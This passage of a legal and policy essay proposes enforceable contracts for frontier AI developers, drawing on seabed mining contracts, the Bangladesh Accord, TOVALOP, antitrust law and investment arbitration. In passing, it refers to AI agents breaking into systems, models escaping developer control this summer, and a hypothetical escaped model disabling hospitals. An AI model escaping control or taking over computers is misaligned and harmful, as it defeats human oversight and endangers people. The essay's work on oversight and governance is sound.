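> This contract covers every model that the developer or an affiliate trains with more computing operations than the limit in the body's rules. It applies from the first day of training, whether or not the developer releases the model.

A seabed contract covers a defined area and a category of mineral, while this clause specifies an amount of computing instead of an area. The computing limit belongs in the body's rules rather than the contract, because parties can revise a seabed contract only if both consent, and a developer with the same right could veto every update. The developer should instead promise to follow the rules as they change, as seabed applicants promise to follow the Authority's decisions.

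The contract should also copy a rule that lets sponsoring states apply stricter environmental laws to their own miners. Otherwise a developer might argue, as Arato feared companies would, that its contract protects it from tougher national laws.

#### Notice before training

> The developer shall notify the body at least 60 days before beginning to train a covered model. The developer shall state where it will train the model, how much computing it expects to use, and which safeguards will be in place.

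Under the International Seabed Authority's rules, a prospector can make a preliminary search for minerals without a contract. Before it starts, it must tell the Authority roughly where it will search, promise in writing to protect the environment, and agree to let the Authority verify that it does. Exploration and mining need approval. An AI contract could similarly require notice above one limit and permission above a higher one. Baker lists both options and says that notice would give states time to meet and discuss precautions.

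Developers would reasonably object that their plans are commercially sensitive. A competitor could learn a lot from the size and date of a training run, so the body should keep these notices confidential.

#### Access for evaluators

> From the start of training, the developer shall let the body's evaluators test the model, with and without its safety filters, and inspect relevant records. Evaluators shall protect trade secrets but notify the member states of any breach or serious danger.

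The precedent for an AI evaluator's access is the International Seabed Authority's power of inspection, together with its confidentiality rules. The Authority's inspectors can visit installations at sea, whereas an AI evaluator would mostly need computer access and a secure place to work. The duty to report is added to avoid the problem with ICRC-style confidentiality.

#### Incident reports

> The developer shall report to the body within 24 hours of discovering that a covered model has caused serious harm, created a serious risk of it, or acted outside the developer's control.

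Seabed explorers must promptly report any incident that has caused or threatens serious harm to the marine environment, and must submit a plan for dealing with such incidents before they begin work. An AI contract should also require a plan, but should set the reporting deadline in hours. The seabed reporting clause covers events during testing, so a developer bound by a similar one could not rely on a research exemption like the one that complicates the EU's case over this summer's escapes.

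#### Power to suspend

> If the body's director has reasonable grounds to believe that a covered model threatens serious harm, the director may order the developer to stop training or using it. The developer shall comply at once. The order lapses after 90 days unless the body's council extends it.

This combines the Council's emergency orders with a power in the Authority's exploration regulations. While the Council is deciding, the Authority's Secretary-General can take temporary measures, for up to 90 days, to prevent serious harm. The Council's 36 member governments can't meet overnight, so someone has to be able to act before they do. The time limit protects the developer from a director who is too cautious or under pressure from a rival's government.

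"Reasonable grounds" is vague, so the body should publish examples of test results that would justify an order. It can't list them all, because evaluators will sometimes find a danger nobody anticipated.

#### Disputes

> Either side may submit a dispute to binding arbitration. The tribunal may decide whether the body exceeded its powers, acted unfairly or broke this contract, but it may not replace the body's assessment of a model's risks with its own. A suspension order remains in force unless the tribunal lifts it.

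The arbitration clause is modelled on the seabed and flu contracts, and the limit on review is modelled on the Seabed Disputes Chamber. The arbitration clause matters as much to the developer as to the international body, because international organisations, including the Seabed Authority, usually have immunity in national courts. Without the clause, a company might have nowhere to bring a complaint. A permanent chamber would develop more consistent rules than a series of separate arbitrators, but states would have to create it by treaty.

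Under the seabed model, only the parties to a contract can sue over it, so a government that thinks a miner is breaking its contract has to persuade the Authority to act. An AI contract should fill this gap, because nobody else could enforce the developer's promises if the AI body became reluctant to act or too friendly with the companies it evaluates. The contract could let any member state ask the body to bring a claim, and let the state bring it if the body did nothing for 60 days. Developers would resist this, since it would expose them to politically motivated claims from governments. A tribunal could reduce that risk by dismissing weak claims early and making the state that brought them pay the costs.

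### Starting without a new treaty

States took nine years to negotiate the Law of the Sea Convention, and it came into force twelve years later. Governments could start an AI scheme sooner by using an existing organisation, as they did with the WHO for flu. The organisation would need the legal capacity to sign contracts, members willing to approve the scheme, and staff who can evaluate a frontier model. The OECD, for example, has the legal capacity, but it normally decides by consensus, so the United States could block the plan.

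Governments could also use a non-profit association instead of an intergovernmental organisation. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an association under Norwegian law, funds vaccine developers and told the negotiators of the pandemic annex that it "embeds contractual obligations for access" in its agreements with them. A similar association could evaluate AI models for a group of governments and sign contracts containing the six clauses with developers, which would be enforceable like any other contracts. But money is a weak inducement for the richest AI companies, so the governments behind the association would have to give it something else to offer, most likely entry to their markets.

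## Binding agreements among the developers themselves

Developers could also contract with one another, without waiting for a treaty or an international body. This became a realistic possibility in September 2026, when Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for AI companies to slow down and several of his rivals agreed.

### The calls to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for pacing AI development. The first was that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, which could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. The second was the Hugging Face break-in, which he saw as a warning. He thought that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over computers across the internet. By "pacing" he meant that companies would continue training but take long enough to make each model safe, and that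 outside evaluators would confirm they had.

His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, the kind of access an employee has. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains models.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Amodei wrote that parts of this would be legally difficult and need government support.
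3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. He thought a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses would be the easiest and a speed limit on self-improving AI the hardest, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

Anthropic committed itself to the first step alone. The second depends on its rivals and the third on governments.

Sam Altman said OpenAI would also take in evaluators. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that Elon Musk backed the plan, and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called its direction correct but wanted parts of it reassessed. Satya Nadella of Microsoft supported independent evaluators but warned against leaving control to "a handful of entities". China's foreign ministry accused American organisations of fearmongering.

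*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published two months later, shifted the emphasis to legislation. Amodei outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI without people), and pacing. By then, Anthropic had started working with embedded evaluators and had taken what he called first steps towards following the rest of the framework voluntarily. He hoped to formalise these steps over time.

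None of this is a contract. Nobody has said what the limit on progress would be, how to measure it or when it would start, so a tribunal would have nothing to apply. Altman's promise about evaluators is more definite, but he made it on social media and asked for nothing in return. Anthropic could not sue OpenAI for dropping it. Each company can also still choose its own evaluators. White notes that Anthropic had recently decided not to submit its Claude Mythos 5.1 model to the British government's AI Security Institute for testing.

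### Clothing brands and the Bangladesh Accord

Competing clothing brands have signed a much firmer agreement. In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Within weeks, dozens of brands had signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh with two international union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, and several Bangladeshi unions. More than 200 brands eventually joined.

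The agreement ran for five years and worked like this:

1. Each brand disclosed its supplier factories, and independent engineers inspected them for fire, electrical and structural dangers.
2. The engineers' findings became public, along with a repair plan that set deadlines. By October 2014 they had inspected 1,106 factories and found more than 80,000 hazards.
3. Each brand had to make its suppliers carry out the repairs. It also had to agree commercial terms that let them afford the work, for example through loans, higher prices or direct payments.
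4. If a factory still refused after warnings, the brands had to stop buying from it.

The brands also paid for the inspections, in proportion to how much they bought and up to $500,000 a year each.

Disputes went first to a committee with equal numbers of brand and union representatives and a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization. Either side could then go to binding arbitration. In 2016 the two union federations brought cases against two brands at the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague, alleging that the brands had neither made their suppliers finish repairs on time nor helped them pay for the work. The arbitrators let the claims proceed in 2017, and both brands then settled on condition that their names stayed secret. The first settlement was confidential, but in January 2018 the second brand agreed to pay $2.3 million, of which $2 million went towards repairs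 at more than 150 factories and $300,000 to a union fund for workers in supply chains.

That is a small sum for a multinational, but most of it paid for the work the brand had allegedly neglected. A developer that skipped its safety tests could likewise have to pay for them.

Any signatory could have brought a claim, but only the unions did. Brands had little reason to sue each other over unsafe factories. They joined because customers were angry, campaigners were naming them, and their competitors were signing. An earlier version of the agreement required four brands to sign before it took effect, and only two had signed when Rana Plaza collapsed.

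Walmart and Gap refused to join, mainly because they feared legal liability, and set up a separate scheme that unions had no right to enforce. Their absence did less damage than one might expect, because safety improvements funded by one brand also protect workers when the factory produces for other brands.

A second agreement replaced the first in 2018. Factory owners and the Bangladeshi courts pressured the inspectors to leave, and in 2020 a local council, with factory owners on its board, took over the inspections. The brands and unions kept their own binding agreement. They renamed it the International Accord in 2021, extended it to Pakistan and renewed it in 2023.

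### Tanker owners who promised to pay

The private scheme that preceded the oil-spill conventions was the Tanker Owners Voluntary Agreement concerning Liability for Oil Pollution (TOVALOP). Seven oil companies drew it up in January 1969, less than two years after the *Torrey Canyon* spill. It took effect that October, once the owners of half the world's tanker tonnage had joined. The liability convention that states adopted the same year took effect only in 1975.

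An owner that joined had to show it had insurance or enough money to meet a claim. If one of its tankers spilled oil, the owner had to clean it up or repay the government that did, unless it could prove it was not at fault. Its liability was originally limited to $100 per ton of the ship's size or $10 million, whichever was less. Later versions raised the limits and also covered private victims.

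A government could take the owner to arbitration over a claim without having signed anything, because the owners had made their promise for the benefit of outsiders and given them a way to enforce it. A foreign government would want something very similar from an AI developer.

The scheme eventually covered more than 90% of the world's tanker tonnage. Owners joined partly to head off harsher national laws. Insurance spread the cost, and the oil companies that hired tankers required membership in their charter contracts, so an owner that stayed out had trouble finding work. TOVALOP ended in February 1997, after updated conventions came into force. By then the industry thought a private alternative would only give governments a reason not to ratify the conventions.

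This voluntary scheme closed when the law was ready, perhaps partly because the owners had presented it as temporary from the start. Voluntary schemes can also take the place of laws, as critics of the White House accord fear.

### A security code that buyers enforce

In 2007 guards from the American company Blackwater killed 17 people in Nisour Square, Baghdad. Three years later 58 private security companies signed an International Code of Conduct on matters such as the use of force, detention and the vetting of staff. By September 2013 about 700 had signed, at little cost. That month a new body in Geneva, the International Code of Conduct Association, took charge of the code. Membership involved certification, monitoring and fees, and only about 135 companies became founding members.

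An independent auditor first certifies a member company against a recognised industry standard. The association then asks for more information on human rights risks before granting its own certificate, and it monitors the company through reports and field visits. Anyone who claims that a member harmed them by breaking the code can complain. The association checks whether the company's own complaints process is fair, may offer mediation, and can tell the company what to correct. If the company doesn't cooperate, the board can suspend or expel it. Governments, civil society groups and companies each hold four of the board's twelve seats.

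The association can't order compensation, and the code creates no new legal liability. Most of the pressure to comply comes from buyers. The US State Department requires membership for its main contracts to guard diplomats, and Switzerland requires security companies based there to sign up to the code before they work abroad. Expulsion could hurt a company that depends on such contracts more than a fine would.

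### Why an agreed delay may be illegal

A pact to slow AI development would require competitors to do something close to selling less, which neither the brands nor the tanker owners promised to do.

Within a week of Amodei's essay, four consumers filed a class action in California against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint alleges an agreement to slow the improvement of competing products. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as the offer and Altman's response as the acceptance. They do not allege that the companies' safety concerns are fake, and their complaint contains no leaked documents because they say the companies agreed "in public". Amodei had written that some conversations would need an antitrust waiver. Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for one, and a colleague added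 that OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs cite these remarks as evidence that the companies knew the risk and went ahead.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law on agreements between competitors, covers much looser agreements than contract law does. A shared commitment to a common plan can be enough, even if its terms are too vague to enforce as a contract. Consumers may therefore be able to sue the companies over an agreement that the companies could not enforce against each other.

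If a court finds an agreement, it has to decide how strictly to judge it. American courts treat some agreements, such as price-fixing, as illegal in themselves, whatever the justification. They judge the rest under the "rule of reason", which compares an agreement's harms and benefits to competition. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) warns that a coordinated delay could look like an agreement to limit output, which might be treated as illegal in itself.

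Even under the rule of reason, safety is a weak defence. The National Society of Professional Engineers once forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would produce dangerous buildings. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected the defence because it amounted to a claim that competition itself was harmful. A developer that defended a pause by saying that racing makes AI dangerous would be making almost the same argument. The developer might do better to argue that customers want products they can trust, and that no company can supply such products while it has to rush. But a sceptical judge could reply that customers are free to buy from a careful company.

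This kind of pact closely fits the description in Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which prohibits agreements between companies that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment" if they restrict competition. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required, even though the companies had not fixed prices. An agreement can be exempt if it promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves real competition in place. A short safety pause might qualify, but the developers would have to prove that it met all four conditions.

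Successful private antitrust plaintiffs in the United States receive three times their losses, and the European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking competition law. These laws could also make a pause hard to enforce. A prohibited agreement is automatically void under EU law, and American courts generally won't order a company to carry out an illegal restraint, so a developer that wanted to escape the pact could argue that the pact was a cartel.

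Developers also can't avoid the problem by signing separate contracts with an outside body. In *Interstate Circuit* (1939), the Supreme Court found a conspiracy among film distributors that had each accepted the same proposal from a cinema chain, knowing that the others had received it and that the plan needed all of them to take part. No sensible developer would pause unless its rivals did too, so separate contracts to pause would also look like a conspiracy.

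#### What rivals can do more safely

Shared safety testing is much easier to defend, because it gives the companies and their customers better information and leaves each company free to decide what to sell and when. Roughly, the risk rises as follows:

| What the developers agree | Legal risk | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| To share test methods and warnings about dangers | Low, if they leave out prices and release plans | Published guidance |
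| To let the same outside evaluators test every model | Low, if each company makes its own release decisions | Published guidance |
| Not to release a model that fails an agreed test | Moderate, and dependent on who writes the test | An independent standards body and a letter from the authorities |
| To stop training or releasing models for a fixed period | High | Legislation, or a government order |

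Companies have used safety standards to keep out competitors. In the 1980s, makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring recruited 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against allowing plastic pipe. The Supreme Court held in 1988 that antitrust law applied to this conduct. An AI standard that only the richest companies could afford to meet would raise the same suspicion, so smaller developers and outsiders should have a say in writing it.

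### What officials and Congress have done

Companies can ask the US Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge their plan, or ask the Federal Trade Commission for an advisory opinion. Just Security objects that these often take months. That is too slow for engineers who have found an urgent flaw but probably tolerable for a formal contract, which would take months to negotiate anyway. Neither a letter nor an opinion prevents private lawsuits or claims under state law, which is a more serious weakness than the delay.

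The White House could offer better protection under section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which gives companies a defence against antitrust claims for actions they take under a voluntary agreement that the government sponsors and supervises. The government used this power to coordinate medical supplies during the Covid-19 pandemic. To use it for AI developers, the government would have to find a threat to national defence or preparedness, and the attorney general would have to find that no option less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose.

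So far the authorities have mostly added uncertainty. In late 2024 they withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors. They later asked for comments on a replacement, but by August 2026 they had issued no guidance on AI safety. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson, giving his personal opinion, said that AI companies were asking for "barriers to entry" as well as an exemption, and that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" (quoted in Godoy, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, 2026). Another senior American official said that enforcers needed to hear more before judging any collaboration, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. The headline of another Law360 article, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, suggests that the administration is less receptive.

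Their suspicion has some basis. Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive, Amodei, proposed slowing it. A pause tends to protect whoever is ahead. Amodei may still be sincere, but this is a good reason not to let the leading companies write the terms alone.

#### The bill to protect coordinated delays

On 23 July 2026, Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, joined two House colleagues in introducing a bill that would allow some of this. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would exempt two kinds of conduct from antitrust law. Companies could share information and assistance about listed dangers, including AI-assisted weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure, theft by hostile states and the loss of human control. They could also agree to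 delay or limit the training, testing or release of AI, if their sole purpose was to reduce those dangers and they first notified the Justice Department in writing.

A company that relied on the exemption would have to prove its good faith and its purpose. A plaintiff would certainly argue that a market leader had commercial motives too, and the bill tolerates only an "insubstantial part" of those. The attorney general could also ask a court to stop a pause that was reasonably likely to increase the listed dangers overall. A government that opposed a slowdown could use this power by arguing that the delay helped China. The notice would be secret, so foreign governments would learn about the pause only if the developers chose to disclose it.

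Such a law has a precedent. In 2014 the authorities announced that antitrust law should not prevent companies from sharing information about cyberattacks, but companies still hesitated, and Congress passed an exemption the following year. Just Security's article cites this exemption as the model. The article is not neutral, because the people who wrote it had developed a similar proposal and advised the bill's sponsors, but it is right that only legislation protects against private lawsuits. Even legislation from Congress would not protect the developers in Europe.

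Earlier in the year, senators had also secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill (Gold, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, 2026). Antitrust specialists mostly oppose any exemption. *AI & Antitrust* (2026), from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, found that the most common view among the experts it asked was that existing law is adequate but official guidance would help. Some feared that Congress would write a bad rule and then leave it in place. The lawyer Evan Miller also thinks that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests (Miller, *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). Miller and these experts are probably right about testing, but a developer's lawyers would be reckless to approve a pause based on guidance alone.

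### Trying the form on a conditional pause

Suppose Congress passes the bill and the EU raises no objection. Several developers then sign a contract to stop training models above a certain size for six months if their main rivals do the same. They need to decide which rivals must sign before the pause starts.

The three older schemes could all begin without some companies. For example, if one tanker owner in ten stays out, the other nine still pay for their spills. But a single holdout among five frontier developers can build the dangerous model that the pause was meant to delay and take the others' customers.

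In a hypothetical example, a six-month pause costs a developer $5 billion if every rival also pauses, but $20 billion if one carries on. The developer values the extra safety at $8 billion if everyone joins and only $2 billion if someone doesn't. It therefore gains $3 billion from a complete pause and loses $18 billion from an incomplete one. A developer thinking of staying out would like the others to pause without it, but if the contract starts only when all of them have signed, staying out gains it nothing and it does better to sign.

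The drawback is that every company on the list gets a veto. A lower threshold, like TOVALOP's half of world tonnage, removes the veto but rewards companies for staying out. For a pause, the list should name every developer that could reach the same capabilities during the six months, and no others.

That list would probably have to include Chinese companies, whose government has shown no interest in slowing down. Just Security cites an estimate by Britain's AI Security Institute that open-weight models, many of the best of which are Chinese, were 4 to 7 months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities in mid-2026. A six-month pause by American developers alone could use up most of that lead. The developers behind them might slow down too, since some train their models on the outputs of American ones, but it would be risky to rely on that. Without Chinese signatories, American developers would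 be wiser to agree to a pause of two or three months, or to a minimum testing period before each release. For example, several developers could jointly offer the US government 90 days with each new model instead of 30, which none of them would want to do alone.

The contract also needs a rule for a newcomer that crosses the size limit during the pause. If the pause continues, the signatories fall behind the newcomer because they kept to the agreement. If it ends automatically, each signatory has a reason to claim that some obscure company has crossed the limit. An independent evaluator should decide whether a newcomer has crossed it, and if one has, the signatories should get the right to leave on short notice.

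Signatories can't do much to punish a company that refuses to join. If they agreed to deny it cloud computing or chips, they would be organising a boycott, which is a separate antitrust problem. Customers and governments have more freedom. Like the charterers and the State Department, they could buy only from signatories, as long as each buyer decided independently.

### Who sues when everyone would rather forget?

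The parties to a contract can normally cancel it whenever they all agree to. If six months of restraint proved expensive, the developers could quickly agree to end the pause, and nobody else would have any right to object. The agreement might also go unenforced. A developer that has secretly broken it is unlikely to sue a rival for doing the same, and one that has kept it may prefer to resume training rather than spend two years in arbitration.

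The contract should therefore give an outside body the right to enforce it. English law makes this fairly simple, because the Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999 lets a contract give a named outsider the right to enforce a term. Once the outsider has told the company concerned that it accepts the term, the parties can't take the right away without the outsider's consent, unless the contract lets them. Most American states have similar rules for outsiders whom a contract is intended to benefit, though the details vary.

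It would be safer still to make the outside body a full party, as the unions were in Bangladesh, because nobody could then dispute its standing or cancel the contract without its signature. A suitable clause might read:

> The trustee may enforce this agreement in its own name against any developer. The developers may not amend, suspend or end the agreement, or settle a claim under it, without the trustee's written consent.

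The trustee should be separate from the organisation that evaluates the models. Evaluators share offices with the developers and depend on their daily cooperation, so they may hesitate to sue them. They should supply the evidence, and the trustee should decide how to use it. The developers should pay for several years of the trustee's work when they sign, so that none of them can withhold its funding later. Unlike a rival, the trustee would lose nothing if a developer broke the pause, so ordinary compensation would be close to zero. It therefore needs the right to an order that stops the training, or to a sum fixed in advance.

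A trustee can also make the pact easier to defend under competition law. Developers would send their training plans to the trustee in confidence instead of showing them to one another, and the trustee would tell them only whether each company was complying.

Finding the right trustee is harder than drafting the clause. The unions in Bangladesh had a strong reason to go to arbitration because their members worked in the factories. A committee of distinguished people with no stake in the result might decide that a lawsuit was too much trouble. Governments have a stake, and TOVALOP gave them the right to bring claims against private owners without joining the agreement. A pause agreement could give governments the same right, for use if the trustee failed to act. It could require three governments to apply together, which would discourage politically motivated claims.

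## Investment arbitration, where companies sue states and can be sued back

The tanker owners let governments bring claims against them under an agreement that no government had signed. Investment treaties, which only states have signed, let private companies take governments to arbitration. Companies have done this hundreds of times, and some governments have sued them back in the same cases, so these tribunals now have a little experience of holding private companies to their duties.

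### How a company gets rights under a treaty it did not sign

In an investment treaty, states usually promise to give each other's investors compensation for expropriation and "fair and equitable treatment", a vague standard that tribunals have applied to broken assurances, arbitrary decisions and unfair procedures. In most of these treaties, each state also consents in advance to arbitrate with any investor from the other state that alleges a breach. This consent is a standing offer, which the investor accepts by filing a claim. The company and the state then have an agreement to arbitrate, even if they never negotiated one.

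Many of these cases go to the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), a World Bank Group institution created by a 1965 convention between states. Article 25 of the convention, reproduced in ICSID's *Jurisdiction of the Centre*, limits ICSID to legal disputes "arising directly out of an investment" between a member state and a national of another member state. Both sides must consent in writing, after which neither can withdraw its consent on its own.

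The convention's drafters were thinking mainly of contracts. According to a background paper by ICSID (2026), every case until the mid-1980s rested on a clause in a contract, and the first case under an investment treaty came in 1987. Treaty claims now make up 78% of all cases ICSID has registered.

The convention's main attraction is enforcement. National courts can't review an ICSID award, although a committee within ICSID can annul it on narrow grounds. Under Article 54, each of the 158 member states must enforce the award's financial obligations as if they were a final judgment of its own courts. That duty covers only money, so a member state need not enforce other orders, such as one to stop training a model.

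Article 55 of the ICSID Convention preserves national rules that protect government property from seizure. Companies have no such immunity, so an award against a developer with bank accounts and data centres in several countries should be easier to collect than one against a state.

### Contracts beyond the reach of national law

Before investment treaties became common, oil companies tried to get similar protection through their contracts. If a country's law governs a contract, its legislature can rewrite the deal. The companies therefore asked for clauses that applied international law or general legal principles, sent disputes to arbitration, and barred the government from changing the terms without their consent.

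*Texaco v. Libya* tested these clauses after Libya nationalised the concessions of Texaco and a partner in 1973 and 1974. The contracts applied Libyan law only where it matched international law, and general principles of law otherwise. Libya refused to take part, so the president of the International Court of Justice appointed René-Jean Dupuy as sole arbitrator. In 1977, Dupuy accepted that international law could govern the contracts and ordered Libya to perform them. Libya settled later that year by giving the companies $152 million of crude oil. Dupuy's remedy was unusual even then, as arbitrators in two other cases about Libya's nationalisations of that period declined to order it to restore the concessions.

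The model AI contract uses the same technique against a developer, but its drafters should leave out the stabilisation clause, which protects a company from changes in the law. ICSID describes one kind that freezes the law as it stood when the parties signed and another that requires renegotiation or compensation if the law changes. Either would give a developer the protection from stricter rules that Arato feared.

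### When the state sues back

Article 46 of the ICSID Convention lets a tribunal hear a counterclaim that arises directly out of the subject matter of the dispute and falls within the parties' consent. Consent is often the obstacle, because many treaties offer arbitration only for claims that the state broke the treaty. A company that accepts such an offer has arguably not agreed to counterclaims by the state.

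#### Urbaser and the right to water

Urbaser, a Spanish company, held shares in a business that had a concession to supply water and sewerage in part of Buenos Aires province. The concession failed after Argentina's economic crisis, and Urbaser and another shareholder brought a claim against Argentina in 2007. Argentina replied that the business had violated local people's human right to water by not investing enough.

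The tribunal in Urbaser's case against Argentina accepted jurisdiction over Argentina's counterclaim because the treaty between Spain and Argentina allowed either side of a dispute to go to arbitration. It was the first tribunal to accept jurisdiction over a human rights counterclaim, according to Guntrip's *Urbaser v Argentina* (2017). In its December 2016 award, it also rejected the argument that companies can never have duties under international law. It thought they must at least not act to destroy other people's human rights.

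But Argentina's counterclaim depended on the investors having a duty to supply water, not just a duty to refrain from harm. The tribunal held that human rights law places the duty to supply water on states, and that a company has it only if a contract or national law imposes it. It therefore rejected the counterclaim on the merits. It also found that Argentina had treated the investors unfairly in one respect, but awarded them no money.

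An AI agreement would face the same difficulty if it gave a tribunal jurisdiction over developers but didn't specify their duties. A state might establish that developers must not deliberately destroy people's rights, but that duty would be of little use against a developer that had skipped a safety test.

#### Oil pollution in Ecuador

Ecuador did better because it relied on its own law. Burlington, a ConocoPhillips subsidiary, and Perenco were partners in two oil blocks in the Amazon. When oil prices rose, Ecuador imposed a windfall tax that eventually reached 99%. The companies stopped work, and Ecuador took over the oilfields. Both companies brought claims in 2008, with Perenco suing under Ecuador's treaty with France. Ecuador counterclaimed for pollution and damaged infrastructure.

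| | *Burlington v. Ecuador* | *Perenco v. Ecuador* |
|---|---|---|
| Decision on the sums | February 2017 | September 2019 |
| Ecuador had to pay | About $380 million | About $449 million |
| The company had to pay | $41.7 million, of which $39.2 million was for the environment | About $54 million |
| Source of the company's duty | Ecuadorian environmental law and the oil contracts | Ecuadorian law, which the contracts required the company to follow |

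Ecuador's constitution makes companies liable for environmental harm even if they were not at fault. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Perenco v. Ecuador* explains that Perenco had agreed in its contracts to obey Ecuadorian law, which included this rule, so the international tribunal was enforcing a national duty. Jurisdiction was also easier to establish in Burlington's case than in *Urbaser*. IISD's *ICSID tribunal awards roughly USD380 million in compensation for illegal expropriation* reports that Burlington and Ecuador had expressly agreed to let the tribunal decide the counterclaims.

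Ecuador asked Perenco for $2.5 billion and received about 2% of that. The two sides' experts disagreed so widely about the pollution that the tribunal appointed its own expert. A tribunal in an AI case could also appoint one if a developer and a government produced conflicting evaluations of a model.

Collecting the money was simple because Ecuador owed both companies much more than they owed it. Burlington and Ecuador deducted the counterclaim from what Ecuador owed and settled on $337 million, and ConocoPhillips was entitled to recover $24 million of the counterclaim from a third party (Oil & Gas Online's *ConocoPhillips And The Republic Of Ecuador Agree To Settlement Of ICSID Award*). A government with a good safety claim against a developer might not owe the developer anything, in which case it would have to find assets to seize.

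A counterclaim also depends on the company suing first. States can start ICSID cases, but ICSID's paper lists only two arbitrations that states have begun under contracts. Tribunals have upheld counterclaims in 11 of the 35 concluded contract cases in which respondents raised them. ICSID adds that counterclaims seem less likely to succeed in treaty cases, where tribunals have rarely admitted them. A signed agreement with the company therefore gives a state a better basis than a treaty for enforcing the company's promise.

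### Treaties that give investors duties

Morocco and Nigeria tried to put such duties in an investment treaty that they signed in December 2016. According to IISD's *The 2016 Morocco–Nigeria BIT*, investors must:

- assess the environmental effects of a project under the stricter of the two countries' laws, and assess its social effects as well;
- apply the precautionary principle;
- uphold human rights and core labour standards;
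- avoid corruption and meet accepted standards of corporate governance.

Article 20 allows lawsuits against an investor in its home country if its decisions cause significant damage, injury or death in the host country. That could help victims whose own courts can't reach the company's headquarters or assets.

Some of these duties would suit AI well. A rule that applies the stricter of two countries' safety laws would stop a developer from moving a risky project to the country with weaker ones. But the treaty lets only investors start arbitration, and it doesn't mention counterclaims. A state could try to bring one under Article 46 of the ICSID Convention, but the investor would reply that it had never consented. UNCTAD (2023), the UN's trade and development body, listed the treaty as not yet in force in early 2023.

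#### The reform talks

A working group of the UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) is drafting a clause to deal with the problem of consent. Under its central sentence, an investor that submits a claim consents to any counterclaim that meets the clause's conditions. UNCITRAL's *Report of Working Group III (Investor-State Dispute Settlement Reform)* (2026) records that the group approved this sentence in January 2026, although some delegates objected that consent cannot be presumed.

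The group disagreed more about which duties should count. The draft had mentioned national law, under which Ecuador had succeeded. Some delegates wanted to keep the reference, while others doubted that international arbitrators had the expertise to apply national law. The approved text refers instead to the investor's "legal obligations to the respondent", including those under "any legally binding instrument to which the respondent is a party".

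Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *From Shield to Reciprocity* suggests that the new phrase could bring in duties from human rights and environmental treaties. That seems optimistic, because the company must still owe the duty to the state, and those treaties mostly bind states, which is why Argentina lost in *Urbaser*. The phrase fits a safety agreement between a developer and a government much better, because both would have signed it.

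The counterclaim clause is not yet in force anywhere. In July 2026 the Commission adopted 11 provisions on procedure, but not this one. It is supposed to become part of a treaty that states are still negotiating, and each state could choose whether to accept it (ICLRC's *Notes from UNCITRAL* (2026) describes what remains to be done). Even if the clause took effect, a developer could avoid every counterclaim by never filing a claim.

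### A standing offer from the developer

An AI safety agreement could close that gap by copying the standing offer in reverse. The developer would consent in advance to claims by states, and a state would not have to wait for the developer to sue. A suitable clause might read:

> The developer consents to arbitrate any claim by a participating state that the developer has broken this agreement. A state accepts this offer by notifying the depositary, before or after a dispute arises. The developer may withdraw the offer only on five years' notice, and withdrawal does not affect a state that has already accepted.

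The rule on withdrawal is essential because, under the ICSID Convention, consent becomes irrevocable only when both sides have given it. Until the state consents, a developer that saw a claim coming could cancel its offer the day before the state filed. States that make standing offers in treaties usually can't withdraw them so quickly. The Energy Charter Treaty, for example, protects existing investments for 20 years after a state leaves. Participating states should therefore notify the depositary of their own consent as soon as the developer signs, so that consent is complete before a dispute arises.

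The offer only provides a tribunal. The agreement also has to set out specific duties and make clear that the developer owes them to each participating state. Otherwise a tribunal could have jurisdiction over a state's claim but find no duty to enforce, as happened to Argentina.

ICSID is probably the wrong place for these claims. If a developer's model escaped and disabled hospitals in a country where the developer had never invested, that country would have a serious complaint but no investment dispute. According to ICSID's paper, an ICSID clause in a contract creates a strong presumption that the deal is an investment, but that presumption may not hold if the developer has put nothing into the country.

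An ICSID clause could even work against the state, because the developer might argue that the safety agreement is itself a protected investment and demand compensation when the state tightens the rules.

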